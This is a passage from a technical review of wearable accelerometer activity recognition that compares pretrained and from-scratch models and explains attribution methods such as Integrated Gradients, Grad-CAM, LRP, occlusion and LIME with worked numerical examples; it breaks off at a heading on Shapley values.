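In August 2026, Bräuer and colleagues published a broader comparison. They tested four pretrained models, including the UK Biobank network and ElderNet, a version of that network adapted to older adults, against four smaller neural networks trained from scratch. The 19 tasks came from 10 datasets and covered activities, falls, sleep, stress, and the wearer's age, weight and height. All models received only acceleration data, and the researchers did not divide any person's data between training and testing.

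They measured classification by AUROC, the probability that a model ranks a randomly chosen window with the activity above one without it. Chance is 0.5 and perfect ranking is 1. After fine-tuning, the best scores on the six activity datasets were:

| Dataset | Best pretrained model | Best network trained from scratch |
| --- | --- | --- |
| PAMAP2 | 0.887 | 0.918 |
| HAR70+ | 0.943 | 0.932 |
| HARTH | 0.987 | 0.987 |
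| USC-HAD | 0.957 | 0.970 |
| WISDM | 0.957 | 0.947 |
| RealWorld | 0.959 | 0.896 |

Bräuer and colleagues conclude that pretrained models have no consistent advantage in activity recognition, although they write at one point that these models "dominate" it. The scores fit the conclusion better. Each of the four pretrained models has at least one of the best scores, so a developer who had to choose one in advance could expect lower scores than the best ones in the table.

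Pretraining helped more with some other tasks. On SisFall, a dataset of simulated falls, the best pretrained model scored 0.985 and the best model without pretraining scored 0.921. For stress, the scores were 0.665 and 0.567, and for sleep all models were close to chance. When models were trained and tested separately at each of seven body positions, ElderNet was best or statistically tied for best at six. This shows that ElderNet can adapt to a position when labels are available, but it doesn't show that a model fine-tuned at the wrist would work at the waist.

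The results for PAMAP2 are hard to reconcile with those of Yuan and colleagues, who found that pretraining raised the F1 score from 60.5 to 78.9. Bräuer and colleagues found that networks trained from scratch beat the same pretrained model. The two studies used different windows and measures, and PAMAP2 has only eight usable participants, so one or two people can determine the result. Network size may also help explain the difference. Yuan and colleagues' network had about 10 million parameters with or without pretraining, while the small networks in the later study had between 0.1 and 2.2 million. A large network trained from scratch on eight people may be a weak baseline for judging pretraining.

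Xu, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Inertia-1*, found a clearer benefit from pretraining. On eight of ten activity datasets, at least one of their pretrained models beat both networks they trained from scratch. But the results depended heavily on the pretraining method. On one freezing-of-gait dataset, one method scored 83.2 out of 100 and another 58.6, while a CNN trained from scratch scored 80.5.

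### Pretrained models against named measures

All four of the smaller models in Bräuer and colleagues' evaluation were neural networks, so their results cannot show whether pretrained models beat handcrafted features. *Learning Human Health and Diseases from 24-hour Wrist Movement* makes that comparison for Sensori, a model pretrained on whole days of wrist movement. When each was used with the same kind of linear classifier, Sensori's learned features beat 22 handcrafted features on all four activity datasets.

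The same study also compared Sensori with 18 named measures of activity, steps and sleep for detecting existing diseases. With basic information such as age and sex added to both, Sensori did significantly better for 47 of 102 conditions and significantly worse for two. The other 53 showed no clear difference, so a developer could use the named measures for those conditions without a demonstrated loss in performance.

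Pretraining on other kinds of data may be less useful. *Beyond the Clinic* (2025) compared simple summaries of wearable data with features from MOMENT, a general model for time series, and the summaries predicted all ten health outcomes better. MOMENT is not specific to movement, so this result doesn't contradict those for Sensori. But it suggests developers should compare a model with a set of simple features before accepting one that is harder to explain.

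### Conditions that favour each choice

With labelled data from only a few dozen people, a large network trained from scratch is a poor choice. Handcrafted features are a sensible starting point, and a fine-tuned movement model may be more accurate. A network becomes a better choice with more data, but even on Capture-24 the network trained from scratch beat the random forest by only 1.4 points. A developer who needs to explain the classifier's decisions might reasonably give up that small gain and use handcrafted features.

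The choice also depends on how the data will change after training. Lu, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *HAROOD*, distinguish changes in the person, the sensor's position, the dataset and the time of recording. If a classifier must work at a new hospital that cannot supply labelled data, Bento and colleagues' results favour handcrafted features and, even more strongly, collecting training data from several sites. If the hospital can label some recordings, fine-tuning a pretrained model becomes a realistic alternative.

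It is less clear how well pretrained models perform without new labels. Sensori's developers fitted linear models to its features in UK Biobank and applied them unchanged to an American study whose participants wore a different device on the other wrist. The correlation between predicted and reference values fell from 0.94 to 0.91 for daily step count, but from 0.91 to 0.59 for time spent in moderate-to-vigorous activity. Other algorithms had calculated the reference values from the same recordings, so the change of device may have affected those values too.

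Sometimes researchers need the value of a specific measure. Drug trials have used average acceleration and the 95th percentile of stride velocity, roughly the speed of a person's fastest strides, to track a disease or the response to treatment. A label such as "impaired gait" cannot replace these measures, because researchers need to know how much a patient's walking has changed, in units that mean the same thing for every patient.

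A network may still be the best way to obtain the measure. *Temporal Step Supervision* cites a step counter that other researchers built by pretraining a network on UK Biobank data, with an average error of 12.5% in daily life. The network's internal features have no names, but anyone can check its step count against a video of the walk. Networks can also help earlier, when nobody yet knows what to measure. Sensori's developers propose using it to identify diseases that leave a detectable trace in movement, before researchers develop a measure for each.

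## Tracing a decision back through the network

A developer who chooses a raw-signal network can use its weights to calculate how much each input sample contributed to a class score. Training uses backpropagation to adjust the weights, but the same procedure can also start from a class score and continue back to the input. The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) all build on this idea. The four methods can produce quite different maps for the same decision, and a network with a single filter is enough to show why.

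### A three-sample example

Suppose a signal has three samples, (0, 2, 0), and the network's only filter subtracts each sample from the one before it. The filter computes 0 − 2 = −2 and 2 − 0 = 2. ReLU replaces the −2 with 0, and the network then adds 0 and 2 to get a score of 2. The signal rises and then falls, but only the fall contributes to the score.

### The plain gradient

The gradient of the score F with respect to sample i, ∂F/∂xᵢ, is the rate at which the score changes when that sample increases slightly. Computing the gradients for a whole window takes one forward pass through the network and one backward pass from the class score to the input, which is less computation than most attribution methods that use a network's internals need.

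In the example, only the second filter position has a nonzero output after the ReLU, so near this input the score equals the second sample minus the third. The gradient is (0, 1, −1). Raising the second sample by 0.1 would raise the score by 0.1, and raising the third by 0.1 would lower it by 0.1.

These numbers measure sensitivity and do not add up to the score. A common remedy is to multiply each gradient by its sample's value, a method called gradient × input, which here gives (0, 2, 0). The third sample now gets zero only because its value is zero. The products add up to the score in this network, but they may not in a network with biases.

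Saturation is a more serious problem. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with the function 1 − ReLU(1 − s), which rises with s until s reaches 1 and then stays at 1. A unit that computes this function outputs 1 for the example's score of 2. A small change to any sample leaves s above 1, so all three gradients are zero. Without the peak, s would be 0 and the output would fall to 0, so the output depends on the peak even though the peak's gradient is zero.

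Softmax causes a milder version of the same problem. The gradient of a class probability p with respect to its own score is p(1 − p), which shrinks as the network becomes more confident, from 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 to about 0.01 at 0.99. This is one reason to explain the class score instead of the probability, as *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) does throughout its survey of attribution methods.

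In gradient shattering, the gradients of a deep network vary almost like white noise from one input to the next. SmoothGrad makes the saliency map steadier by averaging the gradients over many slightly noisy copies of a window of sensor data, but the developer has to choose how much noise to add.

### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients deals with saturation by collecting gradients along the whole way from a baseline x′ to the input x. Its formula is

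IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + u(x − x′))/∂xᵢ du

As u goes from 0 to 1, the input changes in a straight line from the baseline to the actual window. The method averages each sample's gradient along this line and multiplies the average by how far the sample moved. A computer replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps, in the form given in *Pattern-Guided Integrated Gradients* (2020):

IGᵢ ≈ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)/m × Σ ∂F(x′ + (k/m)(x − x′))/∂xᵢ, for k = 1, …, m

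For the saturated unit and a baseline of zeros, s rises from 0 to 2 along the line. The gradient with respect to the second sample is 1 for the first half of the line and 0 for the rest, so its average is 0.5 and the sample's attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1. This equals the change in the output from baseline to input. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that the attributions always add up to this change, F(x) − F(x′), a property they call completeness.

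Developers can use completeness to check whether they have used enough steps. If the sum of the attributions is too far from the actual difference in output, the program needs more steps. For the saturated unit, the sum is 0.9 with 20 steps and 0.98 with 100. Sundararajan and colleagues put the usual number of steps between 20 and 300. For the 82,450 windows in the multiple sclerosis study by Creagh and colleagues, 100 steps would require about 8.2 million gradient calculations, compared with 82,450 for the plain gradient.

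### How the baseline changes the attribution

Without the saturated unit, the example network has a gradient of (0, 1, −1) all along the line from a zero baseline to the input. The samples change by (0, 2, 0) along that line, so Integrated Gradients assigns them (0, 2, 0), with all the credit going to the peak.

If the baseline for every sample is instead the window's mean, 2/3, the samples differ from it by (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3). The gradients stay the same, so the attribution is (0, 4/3, 2/3). It still adds up to 2, but a third of it now goes to the last sample, because that sample is below the mean. The zero baseline alone would suggest that the network detects a peak, while the mean baseline correctly suggests that it detects a drop from one sample to the next.

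Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline with a score near zero, but every constant signal scores exactly zero in this network, so the recommendation does not single out one baseline. A constant baseline of c gives the attribution (0, 2 − c, c), which satisfies completeness for every c.

Gravity makes this a practical problem. If the channel also measured a steady 1 g, every sample would rise by 1 and the signal would become (1, 3, 1), but the score would still be 2. A zero baseline would now give (0, 3, −1), so the last sample would count against the score, while a mean baseline would still give (0, 4/3, 2/3). With a zero baseline, the explanation for the same movement therefore depends on whether gravity was removed first. Sarpong and Commey cite research in which zero and mean baselines could disagree even on the sign of most attributions.

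The line between baseline and input can also pass through unrealistic signals. Halfway between an all-zero baseline and a raw walking window, the average acceleration magnitude is about 0.5 g. This is unlike anything in the network's training data, so the gradients there may mean little. An alternative is to average the attributions over many baselines drawn from real windows, though the computation grows in proportion to the number of baselines. The physical meaning of the replacement signal matters just as much for methods that remove parts of the input.

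### Grad-CAM for one-dimensional networks

Grad-CAM (gradient-weighted class activation mapping) stops at the last convolutional layer and does not go back to the samples. It was designed for images. Aquino, Costa and Costa Filho (2022), in *Explaining One-Dimensional Convolutional Models in Human Activity Recognition and Biometric Identification Tasks*, adapted it to accelerometer signals. For feature map k, with values Aₖ(t) at Z positions in time, the method first averages the gradients of the class score y:

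gₖ = (1/Z) × Σ ∂y/∂Aₖ(t), over all positions t

It then uses these averages to weight the maps and adds them up:

L(t) = Σ gₖAₖ(t), over all maps k

A map contributes a lot where it is strongly active, if more activity in the map would on average raise the score. The image version then applies a ReLU, which keeps only the positive parts. Aquino and colleagues left out this step, rescaled L to between 0 and 1, and repeated its values to stretch it to the length of the window.

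Grad-CAM takes about as much computation as a plain gradient, but its result is much coarser. In the three-sample example, the feature map after ReLU is (0, 2) and both of its gradients are 1, so L is also (0, 2). The second position covers the second and third samples, which Grad-CAM cannot separate. The result is even coarser in real networks. If pooling halves the maps after each of the first three blocks in Aquino and colleagues' four-block network, a window of 151 samples leaves about 18 positions, each covering 8 samples or 0.16 seconds. Each position also depends on a far longer stretch of signal than those 8 samples.

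Grad-CAM gives only one value per position in time because the filters usually span all channels, so it can indicate when something relevant happened but not on which axis. Rescaling each window's values to run from 0 to 1 removes more information. A value of 0 may represent strong evidence against the class in one window and weak evidence for it in another, and every window has a peak of 1, however low the class score.

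Averaging the gradients can also mislead when a fully connected layer follows, because such a layer has separate weights for each position. Suppose a map has the value 1 at two positions, and the next layer weights them by 3 and −1. The score is 2. The average gradient is 1, so Grad-CAM gives both positions equal credit, although the second lowers the score. Sarpong and Commey describe a variant called HiResCAM that multiplies each value by its own gradient. It would give 3 and −1, which are the positions' actual contributions to the score.

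Coarse maps can still help find stretches of signal worth examining. Aquino and colleagues used theirs to find discontinuities in the recordings. They also report that networks trained to identify the wearer focused on longer sections of the signal than networks trained to recognise activities.

### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP starts with the class score and divides it among the units one layer down, in proportion to how much each contributed. It repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the samples. The basic rule is

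Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ zᵢ′ⱼ) × Rⱼ, with zᵢⱼ = aᵢwᵢⱼ

Here Rⱼ is the relevance of unit j, aᵢ is the value of unit i in the layer below, and wᵢⱼ is the weight that connects them. Each unit passes all the relevance it received to the layer below, so the total stays equal to the class score unless biases absorb some of it. The calculation takes about as much computation as one gradient.

For the signal (1, 3, 1), the active filter position computes 3 − 1 = 2. Splitting its relevance of 2 in proportion to the contributions, 3 and −1, gives input relevances of (0, 3, −1).

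This rule becomes unstable when contributions nearly cancel out. If they are 3 and −2.99 and the unit's relevance is 1, the shares are 300 and −299. The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. With ε = 0.01, the shares fall to 150 and −149.5. They now add up to 0.5, so half of the relevance is lost. Researchers usually choose a much smaller ε. Slijepcevic, Horst and colleagues used 0.00001 in *On the Explanation of Machine Learning Predictions in Clinical Gait Analysis* (2020).

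In a ReLU network without biases, LRP's epsilon rule with a tiny ε gives the same result as gradient × input, so it offers nothing beyond that simpler method. An active unit's relevance can be written as its value times some factor, Rⱼ = aⱼcⱼ. Without a bias, aⱼ equals the sum in the rule's denominator, so the two cancel and Rᵢ = aᵢ × Σⱼ wᵢⱼcⱼ. The factors c therefore pass from layer to layer exactly as gradients do in backpropagation.

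The alpha-beta rule treats positive contributions (z⁺) and negative ones (z⁻) separately:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (α × z⁺ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ z⁺ᵢ′ⱼ − β × z⁻ᵢⱼ / Σᵢ′ z⁻ᵢ′ⱼ) × Rⱼ, with α − β = 1

Near-cancellation is no longer a problem, because positive and negative contributions never share a denominator. But the user has to decide how much weight to give the negative ones. For the filter in the example, α = 1 and β = 0 give (0, 2, 0), while α = 2 and β = 1 give (0, 4, −2). With the same network and signal, the last sample is neutral under the first setting and strong evidence against the class under the second.

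| Method | Signal (0, 2, 0) | Signal (1, 3, 1) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient | (0, 1, −1) | (0, 1, −1) |
| Gradient × input | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, zero baseline | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, −1) |
| Integrated Gradients, mean baseline | (0, 4/3, 2/3) | (0, 4/3, 2/3) |
| LRP, epsilon rule with tiny ε | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 3, −1) |
| LRP, α = 1 and β = 0 | (0, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 0) |

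LRP can also give different results for two networks that compute the same function. Suppose one network subtracts the third sample from the second directly. Another first computes h₁, the sum of the second and third samples, and h₂, a copy of the third, and then takes h₁ − 2h₂. The outputs always match, but for the input (1, 3, 1), the rule with α = 1 and β = 0 assigns 2 and 0 to the second and third samples in the direct network and 1.5 and 0.5 in the other. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a basic flaw, and *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) repeats the criticism. Sarpong and Commey are more lenient and say that the standard rules avoid this flaw for certain architectures. The example is consistent with both views, since the epsilon rule gives 3 and −1 in both networks.

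LRP does not always solve the saturation problem either. In the saturated unit above, the ReLU outputs zero, so the unit's output of 1 comes from a constant. The epsilon rule therefore assigns all the relevance to the constant and none to the signal. Sarpong and Commey accordingly list LRP as only conditionally sensitive to inputs that change the output.

### From relevance by sample to relevance by frequency

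All of these maps show where in the window the relevance lies. In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) carry LRP one step further back to find out whether a rhythm mattered. The inverse Fourier transform reconstructs the samples by adding up a constant and a set of waves. Because this addition is a linear layer, one can treat it as an extra first layer of the network and propagate relevance through it without retraining.

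If wave k has the value cₖₙ at sample n, then xₙ is the sum of all cₖₙ, and the relevance of the wave is

Rₖ = Σₙ cₖₙ × Rₙ / xₙ

Each wave receives a share of a sample's relevance in proportion to its contribution to that sample's value, so the total relevance does not change. The signal (1, 3, 1) is the sum of a constant 5/3 and the wave (−2/3, 4/3, −2/3). The epsilon rule gave its samples relevances of (0, 3, −1), so the ratios Rₙ/xₙ are (0, 1, −1). The constant receives 5/3 × (0 + 1 − 1) = 0 and the wave receives 4/3 + 2/3 = 2. The constant's zero is correct because adding a constant to the signal never changes this network's score, a fact that the relevance by sample did not make clear.

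However, any distortion in the map by sample carries over to the frequency map. With α = 1 and β = 0, the samples have relevance (0, 2, 0) and the ratios are (0, 2/3, 0). The constant receives 10/9 and the wave 8/9, so more than half of the relevance goes to the constant, which has no effect on the score. The ratio is also undefined for samples that are exactly zero. Vielhaben and colleagues set it to zero, which for the signal (0, 2, 0) would wrongly give the constant a relevance of 2/3. Windows padded with zeros could have the same problem.

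In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) extend Integrated Gradients to assign relevance to frequencies, or to the components of other invertible, differentiable transforms. For a network with one filter, a ReLU and an average over time, they show that a pure sine wave receives a relevance equal to its amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π. The invented walking signal from earlier has a 2 Hz wave of amplitude 0.3 g. At 50 samples a second, the filter −1, 0, 1 has a gain of about 0.50 at 2 Hz, so over a whole number of cycles the wave would receive a relevance of 0.3 × 0.50 / π, or about 0.05, and the 1 g of gravity would receive none.

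### When the frequency view helps

Relevance by frequency is most informative when the evidence extends through the whole window. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect combinations of four frequencies in a noisy signal. Relevance by sample was spread almost evenly over the signal and did not show what the network had learned. When relevance was computed by frequency, 94% of the positive relevance fell on the correct frequencies, or 80% with stronger noise. Integrated Gradients and gradient × input did equally well when computed by frequency, because the network was nearly linear, so the result supports computing relevance by frequency rather than LRP in particular. With the plain gradient, the shares were only 51% and 46%.

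They also tested whether the method would reveal a shortcut. They trained a network on recordings of spoken digits, with noise added only to the zeros. The network then labelled 98% of recordings with added noise as zero, whatever the digit. In the time view, the only visible sign was some relevance in the silence before and after the word. In the frequency view, the relevance was concentrated below 50 Hz, where the noise was. The vibration of a treadmill motor could go unnoticed in an accelerometer recording in the same way.

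Kechris and colleagues traced relevance in a network that estimates heart rate from an optical wrist sensor. In a window where the estimate was off by less than one beat a minute, the relevance fell on the heart's frequency and its double. In another, where the error was 27 beats a minute, it fell on frequencies unrelated to the heart. In their deletion test, removing the top 3% of frequency components changed the estimate by 66 beats a minute on average, while removing the top 3% of samples changed it by 10.

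For accelerometers, the frequency view can also separate posture from movement, because the constant, zero-frequency part of each channel mostly reflects how gravity falls on the device. High relevance at zero frequency would make sense for distinguishing lying from standing but would be suspicious in a gait classifier. In a network that classifies heartbeats, Vielhaben and colleagues found that the most relevant component in 44% of test beats was the mean of the signal, which cardiologists do not use, and concluded that the network relied on a shortcut. However, as the three-sample example shows, some LRP rules can assign relevance to a mean that has no effect. Adding a constant to the recordings would show whether the labels change.

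A single stumble is best examined in the time view, because a short event spreads over many frequencies. Dividing the window into segments and transforming each one shows both time and frequency, but at a lower resolution. With segments a tenth as long as the signal, the 94% in the synthetic test dropped to 36%. For activity windows of 2.56 seconds, quarter-length segments would space the frequencies 1.56 Hz apart, too coarse to distinguish slow walking from fast.

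Frequency maps can also be misread. Steps produce a sharper signal than a sine wave, so someone taking two steps a second produces components at 4 and 6 Hz as well as 2 Hz. Relevance at 4 Hz may therefore reflect the shape of the steps rather than a separate, faster movement such as tremor. Kechris and colleagues warn that a poorly chosen transform can produce clean-looking but misleading maps.

### The same activities in three kinds of network

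Navakauskas and Dumpis (2025) used LRP in *Wearable Sensor-Based Human Activity Recognition* to compare three types of network. Long short-term memory (LSTM) networks and gated recurrent units (GRUs) process a signal in order and use gates to control what they keep in memory. A finite impulse response neural network (FIRNN) has no such memory and applies learned filters to recent samples. The data came from a phone's accelerometer and gyroscope during sit-ups, walking and climbing stairs.

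They trained 16,500 networks, using 55 settings for each of the three types and 100 random starts for each setting. They then applied LRP to the most accurate network of each type. The LSTM was 98.8% accurate, the GRU 97.3% and the FIRNN 95.7%.

Overall, the gyroscope's y-axis had the highest relevance and the accelerometer's y-axis the lowest. But nearly half of the GRU's relevance was on the gyroscope's y-axis, while relevance in the other two networks was spread over more channels. Relevance also came in short bursts in the LSTM but was more even over time in the FIRNN. Someone using these results to choose which sensors to keep could reach different conclusions from the GRU and the LSTM, although their accuracies were only 1.4 points apart.

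Navakauskas and Dumpis attribute the differences to architecture, but they compared only one network of each type, so they cannot rule out chance. Two GRUs with different random starts might also disagree. They could have checked this using the other trained networks, since there were 100 for each setting. The LRP rules also differed between architectures, because gates need special treatment, so some of the disagreement may come from the method.

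The ranking of sensors is unlikely to hold generally. The study used one dataset and three activities, and the same people appeared in training and testing. Navakauskas and Dumpis also standardised each channel separately for each activity, which is impossible in real use because the activity is not known in advance. This standardisation also removes differences between activities in average signal level and movement intensity, which a network might otherwise have used.

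Slijepcevic and colleagues found more agreement between models. They compared a convolutional network, a simpler neural network and a support vector machine on the forces that people's feet exert on the ground, and the relevance maps were largely the same. The researchers had aligned the steps and rescaled them to a common length, which probably left the models fewer ways to differ. But the maps changed when the researchers also rescaled every force to the same range. The horizontal forces had hardly any relevance before this change and a lot after it, while accuracy did not change significantly. An attribution therefore describes one trained model together with its preprocessing, and may not hold for the activity itself.

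### Choosing a method for a network

Grad-CAM quickly shows which part of a window mattered when a convolutional network averages its last feature maps over time before classifying. If a fully connected layer follows the maps instead, HiResCAM is safer. Neither method is suitable for comparing sensor axes when the filters span all channels.

Integrated Gradients is the best default for scoring each sample in each channel. It works with any differentiable network, including recurrent networks and transformers, without special rules, and its completeness property lets developers check the calculation. Developers should compute it with at least two plausible baselines, such as the window's mean and a recording of someone standing still, and be cautious about patterns that appear with only one of them. Sarpong and Commey cite evidence that very different attention weights in a transformer can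 produce nearly the same prediction, so the weights may not be a reliable explanation of it.

LRP makes more sense when there are too many windows to run Integrated Gradients on and the network consists of ordinary convolutional and fully connected layers. Reports should name the LRP rule used for each layer. Gated networks and transformers need adapted LRP rules, which makes it harder to compare architectures. The plain gradient shows how a small change in the input would affect the score, but not how much each input contributed to it. If the question concerns rhythm, vibration or posture, Integrated Gradients or LRP can be computed for each frequency.

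Sarpong and Commey argue that comparing attributions is informative only if choices such as the baseline are the same. When comparing networks, it also helps to train several copies of each and see how much the attributions vary between copies. None of the four methods works on a random forest, which has no gradients, or on a commercial classifier that returns only a label. In those cases, the only option is to change the input and see how the output changes.

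## Removing parts of the signal and measuring the change

Occlusion is the simplest way to explain a classifier from its outputs alone. A program replaces one part U of the window x, runs the classifier F again and subtracts the new score from the old one:

Δ(U) = F(x) − F(x with U replaced)

In a hypothetical example, replacing one step in the signal with a flat line lowers the walking score from 3.1 to 1.4, so the step has an occlusion effect of 1.7. A negative effect means the score rose, so that part of the signal had counted against walking. If the classifier returns only a label, this method can only show whether the label changes.

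Permutation importance, LIME and Shapley values build on the same idea, and they work on random forests as well as neural networks. With each method, researchers have to decide how much of the signal to remove at once and what to replace it with.

### How much to remove at once

Removing a single sample rarely reveals much, because its neighbours contain almost the same information. At 50 samples a second and 120 steps a minute, a segment of 25 samples covers a whole step. Removing a channel tests whether the network depends on that axis, and removing all of a sensor's channels shows what would happen if the sensor failed. Removing a frequency band tests whether the network depends on a rhythm in that band.

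The choice of unit also determines the cost. Occlusion needs one run of the classifier per unit, plus one for the original window. Exact Shapley values need a run for every possible combination of units, which is 2ⁿ runs for n units. For a window of four channels with 128 samples each, the numbers are:

| Unit | Units per window | Runs for occlusion | Runs for exact Shapley values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
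| One channel | 4 | 5 | 16 |
| 16 samples in all channels | 8 | 9 | 256 |
| 16 samples in one channel | 32 | 33 | 4.3 billion |
| One sample in one channel | 512 | 513 | 2⁵¹², or about 10¹⁵⁴ |

At 1,000 runs a second, 32 units would take 50 days per window, and no computer could ever finish 512.

Dividing the signal into segments of equal length usually works well. *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification* (Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues, 2025) compared eight ways of dividing signals on five datasets, including one of accelerometer recordings of hand gestures. The number of segments affected the quality of the explanations more than the method of finding them, and equal segments did as well as or better than most of the more elaborate methods.

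Papadeas and colleagues divide each segment's score by its number of samples, which can change how samples rank when segments differ in length. Suppose a 10-sample segment scores 0.4 and a 50-sample segment scores 0.5. If each sample gets its segment's full score, samples in the longer segment rank higher. Dividing by length gives 0.04 and 0.01 per sample, so samples in the shorter segment rank higher. The division improved their results in most cases where segment lengths were uneven.

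Dividing the signal into equal segments can cut a step in half, which makes the explanation harder to read. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) uses the named waves of a heartbeat as units in electrocardiograms (ECGs). The equivalent for gait would be the phases of a step, but a program would first have to find them reliably, which is difficult in patients who shuffle. In *GroupSegment-SHAP* (2026), each unit is a group of channels during one stretch of time. Putting the vertical and magnitude channels in the same group would avoid dividing credit between them.

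### What to put in its place

Zero is a bad replacement value in raw acceleration data. If a program sets 32 samples of every channel to zero, the network receives a signal that looks like 0.64 seconds of free fall, long enough to drop two metres, with a jump of about 1 g at each end. The training data may contain nothing like this, so the network's response reveals little about the removed steps.

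After standardisation, zero represents the average of the training data. If everyone carried the phone upright, that average is about 1 g in the vertical channel, and the jumps are much smaller. If half of them carried it upside down, the average is close to 0 g, which again corresponds to free fall.

Even with a sensible average, the replaced segment is flat, as if the walker had stopped for 0.64 seconds. Sitting and standing also produce flat signals, so the walking score may fall partly because the segment resembles them, and not only because a step is missing. In a classifier for freezing of gait, a flat segment could resemble the symptom itself.

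Averaging the training windows sample by sample doesn't solve this problem for walking, because unaligned steps cancel out and leave a nearly flat line. Papadeas and colleagues found that replacing values with zeros or with this kind of average usually worked about equally well. Where the results differed, the average was generally better, although two ways of scoring the explanations disagreed on one gesture dataset. *ShapeX* (2025) proposes a linear replacement to avoid abrupt changes at the edges of a segment, but a straight line between the neighbouring samples would still contain no steps.

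Replacing part of the signal with random noise keeps it varying but makes it too rough. If the noise has the same standard deviation as the invented walk, 0.21 g, the filter −1, 0, 1 would respond nearly three times as strongly to the noise as to the 2 Hz wave, because neighbouring noise samples are unrelated. A network with such filters might respond to the noise as if it were violent movement.

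A replacement segment from another person, the donor, contains real movement. But if the donor was also walking, much of the evidence for walking stays in the window. The two people's steps may also be out of phase, which in the invented example could cause a jump of up to 0.6 g where the segments meet. If the donor was sitting, the window now contains a sudden stop. Averaging the result over many donors makes it depend less on any one of them, but each donor requires another run of the classifier.

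Band-stop filtering removes a range of frequencies from the whole window, so it doesn't create abrupt jumps partway through. If a window contains only a 2 Hz oscillation around 1 g, removing 2 Hz leaves a constant 1 g, which looks like standing still. A real walk would keep its components at 4 and 6 Hz but lose the main rhythm they normally accompany. The filter is useful for testing whether a network relies on a rhythm, but not for finding a single stumble.

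When channels depend on each other, changing only one can produce a signal that no real phone could have recorded. For example, if a program flattens the vertical channel but leaves the magnitude channel alone, the two no longer match. The program should either recompute the magnitude or remove both channels together.

Menadjiev and colleagues try to avoid unrealistic inputs by generating a plausible new segment each time. By default, they draw a segment's missing features from healthy people, so the attribution describes how the patient differs from normal. They also measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's response when they removed parts of the signal. On synthetic data, when they removed parts by generating new segments, the rank correlation with the response was 0.87 for their method and −0.29 for Integrated Gradients. With a simpler replacement, the order reversed,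 with −0.18 for their method and 0.57 for Integrated Gradients.

The method that used realistic replacements took 17.9 seconds per heartbeat, and its generator's uncertainty estimates were poor on the data where the attributions scored best. For activity data, a faster check is to repeat the analysis with two replacements that have different flaws, such as a flat line and segments from other people. A pattern that appears with both is less likely to be caused by the replacement.

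### Permutation importance

Permutation importance takes its replacements from the test data. The program exchanges one channel between windows at random, leaves the other channels in place and measures the classifier's accuracy again. If the original accuracy is A and K rounds of shuffling give A₁ to A_K, the importance is

A − (A₁ + … + A_K) / K

Suppose a classifier's accuracy is 0.90, and shuffling one channel across the test windows three times gives accuracies of 0.71, 0.69 and 0.70. The channel's importance is the average drop, 0.20. The program should keep each window's 128 samples from that channel together and in order, because shuffling them within a window would destroy the rhythm and measure something different. Ten rounds for each of four channels require 40 passes through the test data.

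The result is a global explanation of the channel's effect on accuracy, which can differ from its influence on the output. If a channel corrects the classification of 50 windows and causes errors in another 50, its importance is about zero, even though it changed 100 decisions.

Kundu and colleagues describe a study by Tokas and colleagues that used permutation importance to rank muscle-activity and motion sensors, partly to simplify the classifier. Each channel exchanged between windows is realistic by itself, but the resulting combination may not be. For example, one window could contain vertical acceleration from a runner and horizontal acceleration from someone lying down.

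### LIME

Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations (LIME) approximates the classifier near one window with a much simpler model. In its usual form for sensor data, it has four steps:

1. Divide the window into n units, such as segments.
2. Make many copies of the window, each with a random selection of units replaced.
3. Run the classifier on every copy.
4. Fit a weighted linear model that predicts the classifier's scores from which units were present.

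Let zᵢ be 1 if a copy keeps unit i and 0 if it doesn't. The linear model is g(z) = w₀ + w₁z₁ + … + wₙzₙ, and LIME chooses the weights w that minimise

Σ π(z) × (F(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g)

Here F(z) is the classifier's score for the copy, and π(z) gives more weight to copies that resemble the original window. The penalty Ω(g) keeps the number of units in the explanation small. The weight wᵢ is the attribution for unit i. The classifier must run once per copy, and more units generally require more copies for a stable fit.

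Correlated sensor data make LIME less reliable. In *Interpretable Human Activity Recognition With Temporal Convolutional Networks and Model-Agnostic Explanations*, Bijalwan, Manan Khan and colleagues (2024) used LIME to explain a classifier that recognized seven activities with a mean accuracy of about 98.7%. According to Kundu and colleagues, LIME consistently ranked orientation angles and time as more influential than acceleration. The explanations also varied between examples, which Bijalwan and colleagues linked to correlated features and noise handling.

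Some of this variation may be legitimate, since a network can rely on different features to label different windows. Running LIME repeatedly on the same window, with new random copies each time, would test stability more clearly. If two units are interchangeable and the penalty allows only one of them in the explanation, the one included may change from run to run. The ranking of time also needs checking, because if it means time since the start of the recording, the network may have learned the order in which people performed the activities.

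*Explainable Activity Recognition for Smart Home Systems* (Das, Nishimura and colleagues, 2021) explains a network that used 33 motion, door and temperature sensors over 30 one-minute steps, or 990 inputs. In a smart home, an activity can trigger the same sensor for many minutes, but a standard LIME explanation might include the bathroom motion sensor at 15:24 and leave out the minutes before and after.

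LIME+ extends LIME by also giving the duration of a sensor's influence. It starts from an influential minute and includes the neighbouring minutes in which the sensor's contribution stays within two standard deviations of its average. In a study with 144 people, participants preferred LIME+ to LIME, although both described the same sensors.

This preference does not show that LIME+ describes the network more faithfully. Das and colleagues counted an explanation as accurate if it mentioned at least one sensor near where the activity would be expected to take place. An explanation of "bathing" could count as accurate even if it named only a bathroom sensor that the network had ignored. SHAP scored highest on this measure of plausibility, at 92%.

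### Shapley values and SHAP

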